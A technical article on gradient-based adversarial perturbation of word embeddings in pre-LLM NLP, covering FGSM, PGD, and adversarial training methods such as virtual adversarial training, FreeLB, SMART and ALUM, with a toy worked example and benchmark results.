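# Perturbing word embeddings in adversarial NLP research before large language models

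## Words, vectors and adversarial examples

Natural language processing (NLP) is the branch of computer science that builds programs to classify, translate and generate text. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer. Researchers first studied such inputs closely in image recognition, where they could fool a neural network by changing every pixel by an amount too small for a person to see. Between about 2016 and 2022, they tried to apply the same methods to text. This was difficult because a sentence consists of separate symbols, and a word can't be changed by a tiny amount as a pixel can. Much of the work from those years concerns ways around this problem, most of which use the vectors of numbers that represent words inside a model. Some of the techniques were later used in research on jailbreaks,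 which are inputs that make a language model produce what its developers trained it to refuse.

### From text to numbers

A neural network computes with numbers, so a program first splits the text into tokens and represents each one by an index, its token ID. Tokens can be characters, words or pieces of words. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) uses the example "My grandma makes the best apple pie.", which becomes 36 tokens if split into characters and seven if split into words. Character tokens make sequences very long, while word tokens require a very large vocabulary that still lacks any word first seen after training. Current models therefore use subwords, a vocabulary that includes common whole words, fragments such as "ing" and "pre", and all single characters, so that some sequence of tokens spells any word.

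A token's ID makes a poor input because it implies numerical relationships that don't exist, such as token 400 being twice token 200. A one-hot vector avoids this problem. It is as long as the vocabulary, with a 1 at the token's position and 0 elsewhere, so the third token in a vocabulary of five becomes (0, 0, 1, 0, 0). Real vocabularies typically have 30,000 to 120,000 tokens or more, according to *Structural Self-Supervised Objectives for Transformers* (2023), so their one-hot vectors are almost entirely zeros.

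The model next turns this long vector into a short one, the token's embedding. It does so with an embedding matrix $E$, which has $d$ rows and one column for each token, and whose entries the model learns in training. For a token with one-hot vector $c$, the embedding is

$$e = E\,c .$$

Since $c$ contains a single 1, the product is one column of $E$, so software looks the column up instead of multiplying. For a text of $m$ tokens, *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (2026) gives the same operation as $X = E\,[c_{i_1}, \dots, c_{i_m}]$, a matrix with one embedding per token. Some authors store the embeddings as rows instead, which makes no difference here. Transformers, the architecture of today's large language models, usually add another vector for each token's position in the text.

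In an early example, *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) attacked a movie-review classifier whose dictionary had 10,000 words and one special entry for everything else. The dictionary gave each word an integer, and a lookup turned each integer into 128 numbers. All computation after the lookup was continuous.

*Notes on the Mathematical Structure of GPT LLM Architectures* (2024) points out that one-hot vectors form an orthonormal basis, so each has length 1 and is at right angles to all the others. Any two are therefore exactly $\sqrt{2}$ apart, and *good* is as far from *decent* as it is from *table*. Embeddings, by contrast, have learned positions, and words with similar meanings tend to end up close together. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, show a map of 200-dimensional embeddings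 in which the nearest neighbours of *sweet* include *honey*, *candy* and *chocolate*.

The vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, each embedded as a point in a space of hundreds of dimensions. Almost all points in that space, including those between neighbouring embeddings, correspond to no token. An input is realisable if some actual text would produce its sequence of embeddings. A model can also compute outputs for unrealisable inputs, because the layers after the embedding lookup accept any vector of the right length.

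### Small changes that raise the loss

Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks for the US standards institute NIST, trace evasion attacks back to 1988, and to work on spam filters in 2004. The modern literature starts with Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, who coined the term "adversarial example". They looked for the smallest change $r$ to an image $x$ that would make a classifier $f$ output a chosen wrong label $l$:

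$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x + r) = l, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m .$$

The last condition keeps every pixel within its legal range. The search succeeded for every network and image they tried. Random noise was far less harmful. On handwritten digits, noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the images hardly readable, but the network still classified about half of them correctly. Adversarial changes of about 0.06 reduced its accuracy to zero. The direction of the change matters much more than its size. Theoretical work on the subject continues, for example in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

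An attacker can find the harmful direction by computing a gradient of the model's loss. The loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ measures how badly a model with parameters $\theta$ does on input $x$ when the correct label is $y$. Training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters and adjusts them to reduce the loss. The attacker keeps the parameters fixed and uses the same backpropagation procedure to compute the gradient with respect to the input, $\nabla_x L$. This gradient has one entry for each input number, equal to the rate at which the loss changes as that number increases.

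A norm measures the size of the change. The $\ell_2$ norm is ordinary length, and the $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest absolute change to any single entry. The perturbation budget, $\epsilon$, is the largest norm the attacker's change may have. A budget is hard to interpret without knowing which norm it uses, because a change of 0.25 to each of the 784 pixels in a small digit image has an $\ell_\infty$ norm of 0.25 but an $\ell_2$ norm of 7.

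Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the slow search with a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

Every pixel moves by exactly $\epsilon$, up or down, whichever raises the loss. If the loss were a straight-line function of the input, this would be the best possible attack within an $\ell_\infty$ budget. When the budget is in $\ell_2$ instead, the corresponding step divides the gradient by its own length, a version that *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) lists as the "Fast Gradient $L_2$" method:

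$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}, \qquad g = \nabla_x L(\theta, x, y).$$

This second form is the relevant one for embeddings. Goodfellow and colleagues applied the sign version to digit images with $\epsilon = 0.25$ and got error rates of 99.9% on a simple linear classifier and 89.4% on a stronger network.

They attribute the effect of such small changes to the number of inputs. In a linear model with $n$ weights of average magnitude $m$, shifting each input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign moves the output by $\epsilon m n$. The total effect grows with $n$ even though each input changes by only $\epsilon$, and images have many pixels.

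One step is a crude attack all the same. Carlini and Wagner, in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), stress that its designers wanted speed and were not after the smallest possible change. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard strong attack:

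$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\Big(x^t + \alpha \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of perturbations within the budget, and $\Pi$ moves any point that has strayed outside the budget back to the nearest point inside it. They started from a random point within the budget. From 100,000 random starts on the same image the final losses were tightly clustered, which they took as evidence that other attacks relying only on gradients would be unlikely to do much better. (There is an unlucky clash of terms here. In PGD, "projection" means this return to the budget. In the literature on text, and from here on, projection means replacing a perturbed embedding by the embedding of a real token, usually the nearest.)

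### Access and defence

Both formulas need gradients, and therefore the model's parameters. An attack that uses the parameters and gradients is a white-box attack, and one that uses only the model's outputs is a black-box attack. NIST defines white-box access more broadly, as full knowledge of the system including its training data, and uses "gray-box" for everything in between. Szegedy and colleagues had already found that examples built against one network often caused errors in another with a different design or different training data, so an attacker can compute gradients on their own model and try the resulting examples on someone else's. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, which gives them white-box access to it.

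The main defence turns the attack into a training method. In adversarial training, the developer perturbs the training inputs to raise the loss and then trains the model to classify them correctly. Mądry and colleagues write it as two nested problems:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \Big].$$

The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation fits the parameters to the examples the attack finds. On digit images with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.3, the one-step attack cut an ordinary network's accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4%, while a network trained against PGD kept 89.3% under the strongest attack tested. Colour photographs were harder, and the PGD-trained network's accuracy on them was 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under the one-step attack and 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD. Testing with only a single step would therefore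 have considerably overstated its robustness.

Published results differ on how adversarial training affects accuracy on unaltered inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on an equal mix of clean and one-step adversarial digits, and its error on clean digits fell from 0.94% to 0.84%. They described the method as a regulariser, a way to stop a model from fitting its training data too closely. In the photograph experiments, the adversarially trained network did worse on clean images than an ordinarily trained one, which reached 95.2%. NIST now treats such a loss as a usual effect of the defence. Better generalisation and resistance to attack became separate aims early on, and later work on text pursued both.

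### Why pixels allow this and one-hot vectors do not

Digital images are also discrete, since an 8-bit pixel takes one of 256 values. But the values are ordered and closely spaced, so rounding a perturbed pixel to the nearest legal value moves it by at most half a level. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) explains that the attacker also clips values outside the range 0 to 255. The result is a valid image very close to the one the formula produced.

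Applying the same step to a one-hot vector gives something like 0.98 of one token plus small positive and negative amounts of thousands of others, and no text produces that vector. Rounding it to the nearest one-hot vector only recovers the original, because the step is small. Choosing a different budget does not help either. Any two distinct one-hot vectors are $\sqrt{2}$ apart in the $\ell_2$ norm, so a budget for a single token rules out every swap until it reaches $\sqrt{2}$, when it permits every swap in the vocabulary, sensible or absurd.

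Trying every possible sentence is impractical. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, a seven-word sentence has about 70,000 variants that differ in one word, which an attacker could test one by one, but there are $10^{28}$ possible sentences of that length.

A second difficulty is that text has no convenient measure of whether a person would notice a change. For images, a small norm is a fair stand-in. In *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021) observe that inserting the single word *not* can reverse the meaning of a sentence. If an alteration also changes the correct answer, the altered text is no longer an adversarial example.

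### A made-up classifier with four words

A small example makes the difficulty concrete, and later sections will reuse it. It is entirely invented: no one trained this model, and the numbers are chosen for easy arithmetic. The model reads one word, whose embedding has two coordinates, $x$ and $y$, and computes the score

$$s(x, y) = 2x - 4y^2 .$$

A positive score $s$ means the word is favourable, and a negative score means it is not. When the correct label is "favourable", the loss is $\log(1 + e^{-s})$, which is close to zero for a large positive score and grows as the score falls. The vocabulary has four words.

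| Word | Embedding | Score | Loss if the label is "favourable" |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | (1, 0.5) | 1.00 | 0.31 |
| decent | (0.8, 0.9) | −1.64 | 1.82 |
| bad | (−0.5, 0.5) | −2.00 | 2.13 |
| table | (1.2, −1) | −1.60 | 1.78 |

The classifier is right about *good* and *bad* but wrong about *decent*, which most people would call mildly favourable. Replacing *good* with *decent* therefore produces an adversarial example. Replacing *good* with *bad* also changes the prediction, but that change is correct because the meaning has changed too.

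We can attack the word *good* with the one-step method and an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.2. The gradient of the loss at (1, 0.5) is about (−0.54, 1.08), so the loss rises if $x$ falls and $y$ grows. Dividing the gradient by its length, 1.20, and multiplying by 0.2 gives a step of about (−0.09, 0.18), which leads to the point (0.91, 0.68). The score there is −0.02, which flips the prediction.

The flip depends on the curve in the score function. A straight-line estimate from *good* gives a score of 0.11 after the step, which is still favourable, but the $y^2$ term makes the score drop faster with distance. PGD accounts for this by recomputing the gradient along the way. With the same budget, it ends near (0.93, 0.69) with a score of −0.03, making it a slightly stronger attack.

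Either attack is a success by the standards of image research, but no word lies at (0.91, 0.68) or (0.93, 0.69). The closest word to *good* is *decent*, 0.45 away, so *good* is the only word within the budget and the attacker has no replacement to type.

Researchers responded in three ways. Some perturbed the vector anyway. In *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016) trained on the perturbed vectors to improve generalisation, and gave up the claim that they were defending against an attacker. Others used the gradient to pick a real token. HotFlip, an attack by Ebrahimi and colleagues (2017), uses token flips, which replace one token with another according to a gradient-based estimate of the change in loss. The third approach was relaxation, which replaces the discrete choice of token with a continuous quantity that gradient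 descent can adjust. Guo and colleagues used a table of probabilities over the vocabulary and drew actual tokens from it at the end.

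## Adversarial training on embeddings as a regulariser

Miyato and colleagues perturbed embeddings during training to make a classifier more accurate on ordinary text. Their classifier was an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text one word at a time and keeps a running summary. Before training it to classify, they trained it to predict the next word in both labelled and unlabelled texts.

### Keeping the scale of the embeddings fixed

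Pixel values have a fixed range, but a model learns its own embeddings and can make them longer. If every embedding becomes ten times longer and the next layer compensates, the model's outputs stay the same, but a perturbation of a given length has only about a tenth of the effect. In the made-up classifier above, the one-step attack with a budget of 0.2 lowered the score of *good* from 1.00 to −0.02. With all the coordinates multiplied by ten and the score function rescaled to match, the same attack lowers the score only to 0.91. A model trained against perturbations could therefore reduce its loss by lengthening its embeddings, without learning anything about the texts.

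Miyato and colleagues closed this loophole by normalising each embedding $v_k$:

$$\bar v_k = \frac{v_k - \mathrm{E}(v)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(v)}}, \qquad \mathrm{E}(v) = \sum_j f_j v_j, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(v) = \sum_j f_j \big(v_j - \mathrm{E}(v)\big)^2 .$$

Here $f_j$ is the frequency of word $j$ in the training texts, and the formula applies to each coordinate separately. Every coordinate then has mean 0 and variance 1 over the running text, whatever scale the model learns. Normalisation alone did not improve accuracy. On movie reviews, the ordinary classifier's error rate was 7.39% with it and 7.33% without it. Sachan, Zaheer and Salakhutdinov (2019), in *Revisiting LSTM Networks for Semi-Supervised Text Classification via Mixed Objective Function*, later left normalisation out because it lowered accuracy in their first experiments.

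### The adversarial loss

Let $s$ be the normalised embeddings of a whole text, joined into one long vector, and let $p(y \mid s; \theta)$ be the probability that the model gives to the correct label $y$. At each training step the perturbation is

$$r_{\text{adv}} = -\epsilon \,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}, \qquad g = \nabla_s \log p(y \mid s; \hat\theta).$$

This is the one-step $\ell_2$ attack from the previous section. It has a minus sign because $g$ points towards a higher probability for the correct label, and the perturbation has to lower that probability. Here $\hat\theta$ is a frozen copy of the current parameters, so training treats $r_{\text{adv}}$ as a fixed vector and does not backpropagate through its calculation.

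The model then classifies the perturbed text, and its average loss over the $N$ labelled examples is

$$L_{\text{adv}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \log p\big(y_n \mid s_n + r_{\text{adv},n};\, \theta\big).$$

Miyato and colleagues added this to the ordinary loss on the clean text, so the model had to get both versions right.

The budget $\epsilon$ covers the whole text, and words with larger gradients receive a larger share of it. A value of 5 worked well on the movie reviews. An average review had 239 words, each represented by 256 coordinates with variance 1, so its full vector had a norm of about 247, and the perturbation was about 2% of that.

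### Virtual adversarial training

The adversarial loss needs a correct label, and most text has none. Virtual adversarial training, which Miyato and other colleagues had developed for images, replaces the label with the model's own prediction on the clean input. It measures the change in that prediction with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}[p \,\|\, q] = \sum_k p_k \log \frac{p_k}{q_k},$$

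which is zero when two probability distributions are equal and grows as they move apart. The loss averages over all $N'$ texts, labelled and unlabelled:

$$L_{\text{v-adv}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{N'} \sum_{n=1}^{N'} \mathrm{KL}\Big[p(\cdot \mid s_n; \hat\theta) \,\Big\|\, p(\cdot \mid s_n + r_{\text{v-adv},n}; \theta)\Big].$$

Minimising it makes the model's output change little when a text's embeddings are perturbed slightly, whether or not the model's prediction for that text is correct.

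Finding the worst perturbation is harder here because the divergence is at its minimum, zero, when there is no perturbation, so its gradient is also zero and gives no direction to follow. The direction has to come from the curvature instead. For a small perturbation $r$, the divergence is approximately $\tfrac{1}{2} r^\top H r$, where $H$ is the matrix of its second derivatives at $r = 0$, so the most harmful direction is the eigenvector of $H$ with the largest eigenvalue.

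The power method finds that eigenvector by multiplying a random vector by $H$ again and again, which stretches it most along the dominant direction. For a typical review, $H$ would have about 61,000 rows and as many columns, far too many to compute. But the gradient of the divergence at a small random vector $d$ is approximately $Hd$, so ordinary backpropagation performs the multiplication without ever building the matrix. Miyato and colleagues used a single multiplication:

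$$r_{\text{v-adv}} = \epsilon \,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}, \qquad g = \nabla_{s+d}\, \mathrm{KL}\Big[p(\cdot \mid s; \hat\theta) \,\Big\|\, p(\cdot \mid s + d; \hat\theta)\Big].$$

In the four-word classifier, one multiplication is enough, because a model with two classes has only one direction in which its output changes to first order. At *good*, this direction lies along the line the earlier attack followed, and its sign depends on the random vector. A step of 0.2 one way lowers the probability of "favourable" from 0.73 to 0.49, and a step the other way raises it to 0.85. Ordinary adversarial training would take only the harmful step, whereas virtual adversarial training penalises a large change either way.

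### What happened on movie reviews

The main test used IMDB, a collection of movie reviews with 25,000 labelled for training, 25,000 for testing and 50,000 unlabelled. The baseline had the same pre-training and used dropout on the embeddings, which randomly sets some of their entries to zero during training.

| Training method | Test error |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 7.39% |
| Random noise, labelled reviews | 7.20% |
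| Random noise, labelled and unlabelled reviews | 6.78% |
| Adversarial | 6.21% |
| Virtual adversarial | 5.91% |
| Adversarial and virtual adversarial together | 6.09% |

On a test set of 25,000 reviews, differences of about 0.2 percentage points could be due to chance. These include the differences between the baseline and noise on labelled reviews, and between virtual adversarial training and the combination. The improvements of 1.18 and 1.48 points over the baseline are much too large to be due to chance. Virtual adversarial training made roughly 370 fewer mistakes than the baseline and matched the best published result of the time, an error rate of 5.94% from a more complicated model.

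In the noise experiment with unlabelled reviews, Miyato and colleagues kept the KL loss and replaced only the adversarial perturbation with Gaussian noise. Smoothing the model in random directions accounted for 0.61 points of the improvement, and choosing the worst direction added another 0.87.

Noise is weaker because a random vector in a high-dimensional space is almost at right angles to any given direction, including the gradient of the loss. In $n$ dimensions, a random unit vector's component along the gradient has a typical size of $1/\sqrt{n}$. For an average IMDB review, whose embeddings have about 61,000 coordinates, that is 0.4% of the vector's length. To first order, noise therefore changes the loss about 250 times less than an adversarial perturbation of the same length, and half the time it lowers the loss.

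Virtual adversarial training also prevented overfitting for longer. Late in training, the adversarially trained model began to overfit, even on the task of resisting perturbations, because it was trained on perturbed versions of only the labelled reviews. Virtual adversarial training used the unlabelled reviews too, and its test loss stayed low.

Adversarial training and virtual adversarial training also reduced error on three other datasets, by smaller margins. On Amazon reviews of electronics, the error fell from 6.24% to 5.61% and 5.54% respectively. On Reuters news topics it fell from 7.40% to 7.12% and 7.05%, and on Wikipedia categories from 0.90% to 0.79% and 0.76%.

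Rotten Tomatoes, a set of short snippets from film reviews, was an exception. Adversarial training reduced the error from 17.9% to 16.8%, but virtual adversarial training increased it to 19.1%. Miyato and colleagues suspected that the unlabelled data had outweighed the labelled data. The dataset had only 9,596 labelled snippets, averaging 20 words, against nearly eight million unlabelled Amazon reviews, and each training step used 64 labelled texts and 512 texts for the virtual adversarial loss. A model can reduce that loss to zero by making the same prediction for every text. Combining the two losses gave the labelled data more weight and reduced the error to 16.6%, so virtual adversarial training could still help.

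### *Good* and *bad* move apart

Training also rearranged the embeddings. A model that has learned to predict the next word places *good* and *bad* close together, since both can describe the same nouns. In the baseline, *bad* was the third-nearest neighbour of *good*, after *great* and *decent*. Random noise on labelled reviews moved it only to sixth. It was 19th after adversarial training and 21st after virtual adversarial training, and the cosine distance between the two words grew from 0.361 to 0.463 and 0.464 respectively. *Good* fell from fourth to 36th among the neighbours of *bad*.

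The loss should produce this effect. If two words of opposite meaning lie close together, a small perturbation can move one most of the way to the other, and the model will misclassify the result. Moving the words apart lowers the loss and also makes the embeddings more useful for judging sentiment. This is a plausible reason for the better accuracy on clean reviews, although a list of neighbours can't show that the change in the embeddings caused the improvement.

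### A retest against a stronger baseline

Some of the improvement depended on how weak the baseline was. Sachan and colleagues trained an LSTM that read each review in both directions, with a larger vocabulary and no language-model pre-training beyond its word vectors. Its error on IMDB was 6.43% without perturbations and 5.96% with adversarial training, an improvement of 0.47 points compared with the 1.18 that Miyato and colleagues had found.

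With labelled reviews alone, the virtual adversarial loss gave an error of 5.98%, practically the same as the adversarial loss. Adding unlabelled reviews lowered the error to 5.52%, so the advantage over ordinary adversarial training seems to come from the extra data. That data included the test reviews without their labels, which makes the test easier than classifying reviews the model has never seen. The improvement stopped at about 25,000 unlabelled reviews, as many as there were labelled ones, and beyond that the error rose sharply, which fits the explanation for Rotten Tomatoes.

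Combining both losses with a term that rewards confident predictions lowered the error to 4.32%, and to 4.15% in a larger model with three LSTM layers. The plain classifier took about 15 minutes to train on one graphics card, while the combined version took about 15 hours, with roughly 45 passes through the data at 20 minutes each.

### FreeLB and pre-trained transformers

By 2019 most researchers had replaced LSTMs with pre-trained transformers. BERT, from Google, learned from large amounts of unlabelled text by filling in missing words, and RoBERTa used the same design with about ten times as much text. Researchers fine-tune such a model for a particular task by training it a little further on labelled examples. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019) added adversarial training to fine-tuning in *FreeLB*. Like Miyato and colleagues, they wanted better accuracy on clean text, although they also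 noted that perturbing embeddings gives a strictly stronger adversary than changing words.

Zhu and colleagues started from the nested objective of Mądry and colleagues, but replaced the image with the matrix $X$ of token embeddings, so that $f_\theta(X + \delta)$ is the model's output for the perturbed text. The budget limits the Frobenius norm $\|\delta\|_F$, which is the Euclidean length of the perturbation treated as one long vector. Zhu and colleagues did not perturb the position vectors or normalise the embeddings.

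Training with PGD is expensive. A $K$-step attack needs $K$ forward and backward passes through the network, and only then can training make its one update. But a backward pass that computes the gradient for the perturbation can also compute the gradient for the parameters at almost no extra cost. PGD training throws this second gradient away at every step except the last. FreeLB, short for "free large-batch", keeps it. For each batch of examples, it works as follows:

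1. Start from a small random perturbation $\delta_0$ and an empty total $g_0 = 0$.
2. Run the model forward and backward on $X + \delta_{t-1}$, and add a share of the parameter gradient to the total: $g_t = g_{t-1} + \frac{1}{K} \nabla_\theta L(f_\theta(X + \delta_{t-1}), y)$.
3. Use the input gradient $g_{\text{adv}}$ from the same pass to move the perturbation uphill by $\alpha\, g_{\text{adv}} / \|g_{\text{adv}}\|_F$, and pull it back inside the budget if it has left.
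4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been $K$ passes, then update the parameters once with $g_K$.

The update is the same as for a batch $K$ times larger that contains every example at $K$ points along the gradient ascent, which is why the method is called FreeLB, short for "free large-batch". An earlier method, FreeAT, updated the parameters after each ascent step, so it applied each perturbation to a model that had changed since the perturbation was computed.

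FreeLB's attack is rather mild in practice. Zhu and colleagues used $K = 2$ or $K = 3$, and the parameter gradient only includes the points up to $\delta_{K-1}$. With two steps, half of that gradient therefore comes from randomly perturbed embeddings and half from embeddings after a single ascent step.

During RoBERTa's fine-tuning, dropout switches off a random set of units in each pass, so every ascent step would attack a slightly different network. Zhu and colleagues therefore drew the random set once per batch and used it for all $K$ steps. On CoLA, which tests whether a model can judge if sentences are grammatical, the ordinary model scored 67.57, FreeLB with a new set at each step scored 69.31, and FreeLB with a fixed set scored 71.12.

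### How large the gains were

The main benchmark was GLUE, which combines scores from nine language-understanding tasks. On its hidden test sets, FreeLB raised BERT-base's score from 78.3 to 79.4 and RoBERTa-large's from 88.5 to 88.8. The RoBERTa scores are for ensembles, which combine the predictions of several models. FreeLB's ensemble used seven models for each task.

The results behind these averages varied by task. BERT-base's score rose from 66.4 to 70.1 on RTE, which involves judging whether one sentence follows from another, and from 52.1 to 54.5 on CoLA. Its F1 score fell from 88.9 to 88.1 on MRPC, which involves judging whether two sentences are paraphrases.

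Fine-tuning results also vary with the random seed, which sets the order of the examples and the starting values of any new layers. Zhu and colleagues ran RoBERTa-large five times for each method on the development sets, which have public answers. The table gives the medians, with the standard deviations in brackets.

| Task | Training examples | Ordinary fine-tuning | FreeLB | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
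| RTE | 2,500 | 85.61 (1.67) | 88.13 (1.21) | 2.52 |
| MRPC | 3,700 | 90.69 (0.54) | 91.42 (0.72) | 0.73 |
| STS-B (sentence similarity) | 7,000 | 92.20 (0.2) | 92.67 (0.08) | 0.47 |
| CoLA | 8,500 | 67.57 (1.30) | 71.12 (0.90) | 3.55 |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 67,000 | 96.56 (0.3) | 96.79 (0.2) | 0.23 |

If we treat the medians as means, the gains on CoLA and STS-B are about five times their standard error and the gain on RTE is a little under three times, so these three gains are probably real. The gains on MRPC and SST-2 are less than twice their standard error, and five runs are too few to rule out chance.

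Results from single runs can differ from the medians. For a separate analysis, Zhu and colleagues list one set of scores in which FreeLB beats the ordinary model on CoLA by 71.40 to 69.91, less than half the gap between the medians. In the same list, the ordinary model scores higher on MRPC, with 91.67 against FreeLB's 91.17.

The development scores may also overstate FreeLB's benefit. Zhu and colleagues chose the budget, step size and number of steps separately for each task, and if they used the development sets to choose, that would raise the scores on those sets. On the hidden test sets, FreeLB's RoBERTa ensemble gained only 0.5 points on RTE and 0.2 on CoLA. An ensemble already averages out some of the errors that a regulariser would remove, so these gains are not directly comparable with those on the development sets. But the test gain was also smaller on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice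 questions. FreeLB beat Zhu and colleagues' own RoBERTa baseline by 1.25 points on the development set, but beat the published RoBERTa score by only 0.1 on the test set.

FreeLB seems to help noticeably on tasks with a few thousand examples and only slightly elsewhere. It improved ALBERT, another pre-trained transformer, as well as RoBERTa. ALBERT's median score rose from 71.4 to 73.1 on CoLA and from 89.2 to 89.9 on RTE.

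### SMART changes the loss, ALUM the stage of training

FreeLB went back to using labels in its adversarial loss, but *SMART* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2019) returned to the virtual adversarial idea and applied it to fine-tuning. It added to the ordinary loss on clean text a penalty for the largest change in the model's output that a perturbation within the budget could cause. It measured this change with a symmetrised KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}[p\|q] + \mathrm{KL}[q\|p]$, for classification and with the squared difference for regression.

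SMART also has a second component, which penalises the model at each step if its outputs on the training texts move too far from those of a running average of its earlier versions. This "proximal" term involves no perturbation and is meant to stop a large model from forgetting what it learned in pre-training when it is fine-tuned on a small dataset.

The combination raised BERT-base's score on RTE from 63.5 to 71.2. The gain was smaller on MNLI, a similar task with 393,000 training examples, where the score rose from 84.5 to 85.6. Jiang and colleagues removed the components one at a time to find out which was responsible.

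| | RTE | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 63.5 | 84.5 |
| SMART | 71.2 | 85.6 |
| SMART without the adversarial penalty | 70.8 | 84.8 |
| SMART without the proximal term | 71.2 | 85.4 |

On MNLI, the adversarial penalty produced most of the gain. On RTE, either component alone produced nearly all of it, so a method without adversarial perturbations did about as well as one with them. Any sensible restraint on fine-tuning may help on a dataset as small as RTE. This is also relevant to FreeLB, since RTE was one of its best results.

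SMART's perturbations were also extremely small, with no coordinate allowed to move by more than $10^{-5}$. Even for a text of 512 tokens with 1,024 numbers each, this limits the perturbation's Euclidean length to about 0.007, while FreeLB's limits ranged from 0.15 to 0.6 on the eight tasks for which it reports development scores. It is a little surprising that such small perturbations help at all, because near zero the KL divergence shrinks with the square of the perturbation.

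Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models*, applied the same penalty during pre-training. Their method, ALUM, drops the proximal term, takes one ascent step per example, and adds the penalty only in the second half of pre-training. They preferred the virtual adversarial loss because pre-training labels are unreliable. The label for a missing word is whatever the original text contained, but another word would often have fitted equally well.

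An ALUM step takes about one and a half times as long as an ordinary one, so the extra computation might explain part of any improvement. Liu and colleagues checked this by training a second BERT for 1.6 million steps instead of one million, which took about as long as training with ALUM. On SQuAD, a test of answering questions about a passage, ordinary BERT had an F1 score of 88.5, the longer-trained BERT 89.6 and ALUM 90.8. Longer training therefore accounted for about half of the improvement. On a harder version of the test, which includes some unanswerable questions, the corresponding scores were 76.5, 77.8 and 80.2, so longer training accounted for just over a third.

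They also continued pre-training RoBERTa-large for another 100,000 steps. Ordinary pre-training barely changed the results, raising MNLI from 90.2 to 90.3, while ALUM raised it to 90.9. The gains on the other GLUE tasks were mostly below one point, and STS-B fell from 92.4 to 92.1.

### Why accuracy on clean text rose

For image models, Zhu and colleagues cited losses in clean accuracy of up to 10% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and 15% on the larger ImageNet. They called the opposite result for language surprising, and they and others proposed several explanations.

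Liu and colleagues offered two hypotheses and left both for future work. One is that unlabelled data resolves the conflict, because the studies that found a conflict had mostly used labelled data alone. This can't be the whole explanation, since Sachan and colleagues improved their classifier by adversarial training on labelled reviews, with only the word vectors pre-trained.

The other hypothesis, suggested by Liu and colleagues, is that shifts in embedding space stay closer to real data than shifts in pixels do, since neighbouring embeddings tend to have related meanings. Researchers often picture real data as lying on a thin surface, or manifold, within the space of all possible inputs. Perturbations that stay close to this surface resemble real variation and can improve generalisation, while those that leave it train the model on inputs it will never receive. Liu and colleagues did not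 measure how close embedding shifts stay to the surface, and a slightly shifted embedding still corresponds to no token.

Zhu and colleagues suggested smoothness as an explanation for the better generalisation. They used a 2,000-step attack on the embeddings to search for the largest increase in loss near each development example that all the models classified correctly. On CoLA the median increase was 0.00061 for the ordinary model and 0.00014 for FreeLB, and FreeLB also had the smallest median on RTE and MRPC. This agrees with the theory that a model whose output is stable around its training examples should generalise better. But the increases varied greatly between examples. For the ordinary model on RTE, the standard deviation was about 3,000 times the median, so a few examples remained far more fragile than the typical one.

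A simpler explanation is that the two fields chose their budgets for different purposes. In image research, the budget is the largest change an attacker can make that remains hard to see, and the defender has to accept any resulting loss of clean accuracy. In the text experiments, Miyato and colleagues tuned $\epsilon$ for the best performance on held-out clean reviews, and a value close to zero would have been nearly the same as ordinary training. Tuning this way makes a loss of accuracy unlikely, though one still occurred on Rotten Tomatoes.

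Dataset size probably also matters. The largest gains from FreeLB and SMART were on tasks with a few thousand labelled examples, where overfitting is worst. Goodfellow and colleagues also saw a gain on images, where training on one-step adversarial examples reduced the error on clean digits. These results suggest that small perturbations act as a regulariser in both fields, and that accuracy falls when the perturbation budget is large enough to stop an attacker. Training text classifiers with budgets far above the best value would test this directly.

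### Noise in instruction tuning, and a recent use of FreeLB

Large generative language models have since replaced fine-tuned BERT for many tasks. Random noise, the weak control in the movie-review experiments, has worked better with these models. In *NEFTune*, Jain, Chiang and colleagues (2023) added random noise to the embeddings during instruction tuning, the stage at which a model learns to follow requests from example answers. LLaMA-2-7B, an open-weight model from Meta, scored 29.79% on AlpacaEval after ordinary tuning on the Alpaca dataset and 64.69% with noise. On three newer instruction datasets, the improvements were between 8% and 10%.

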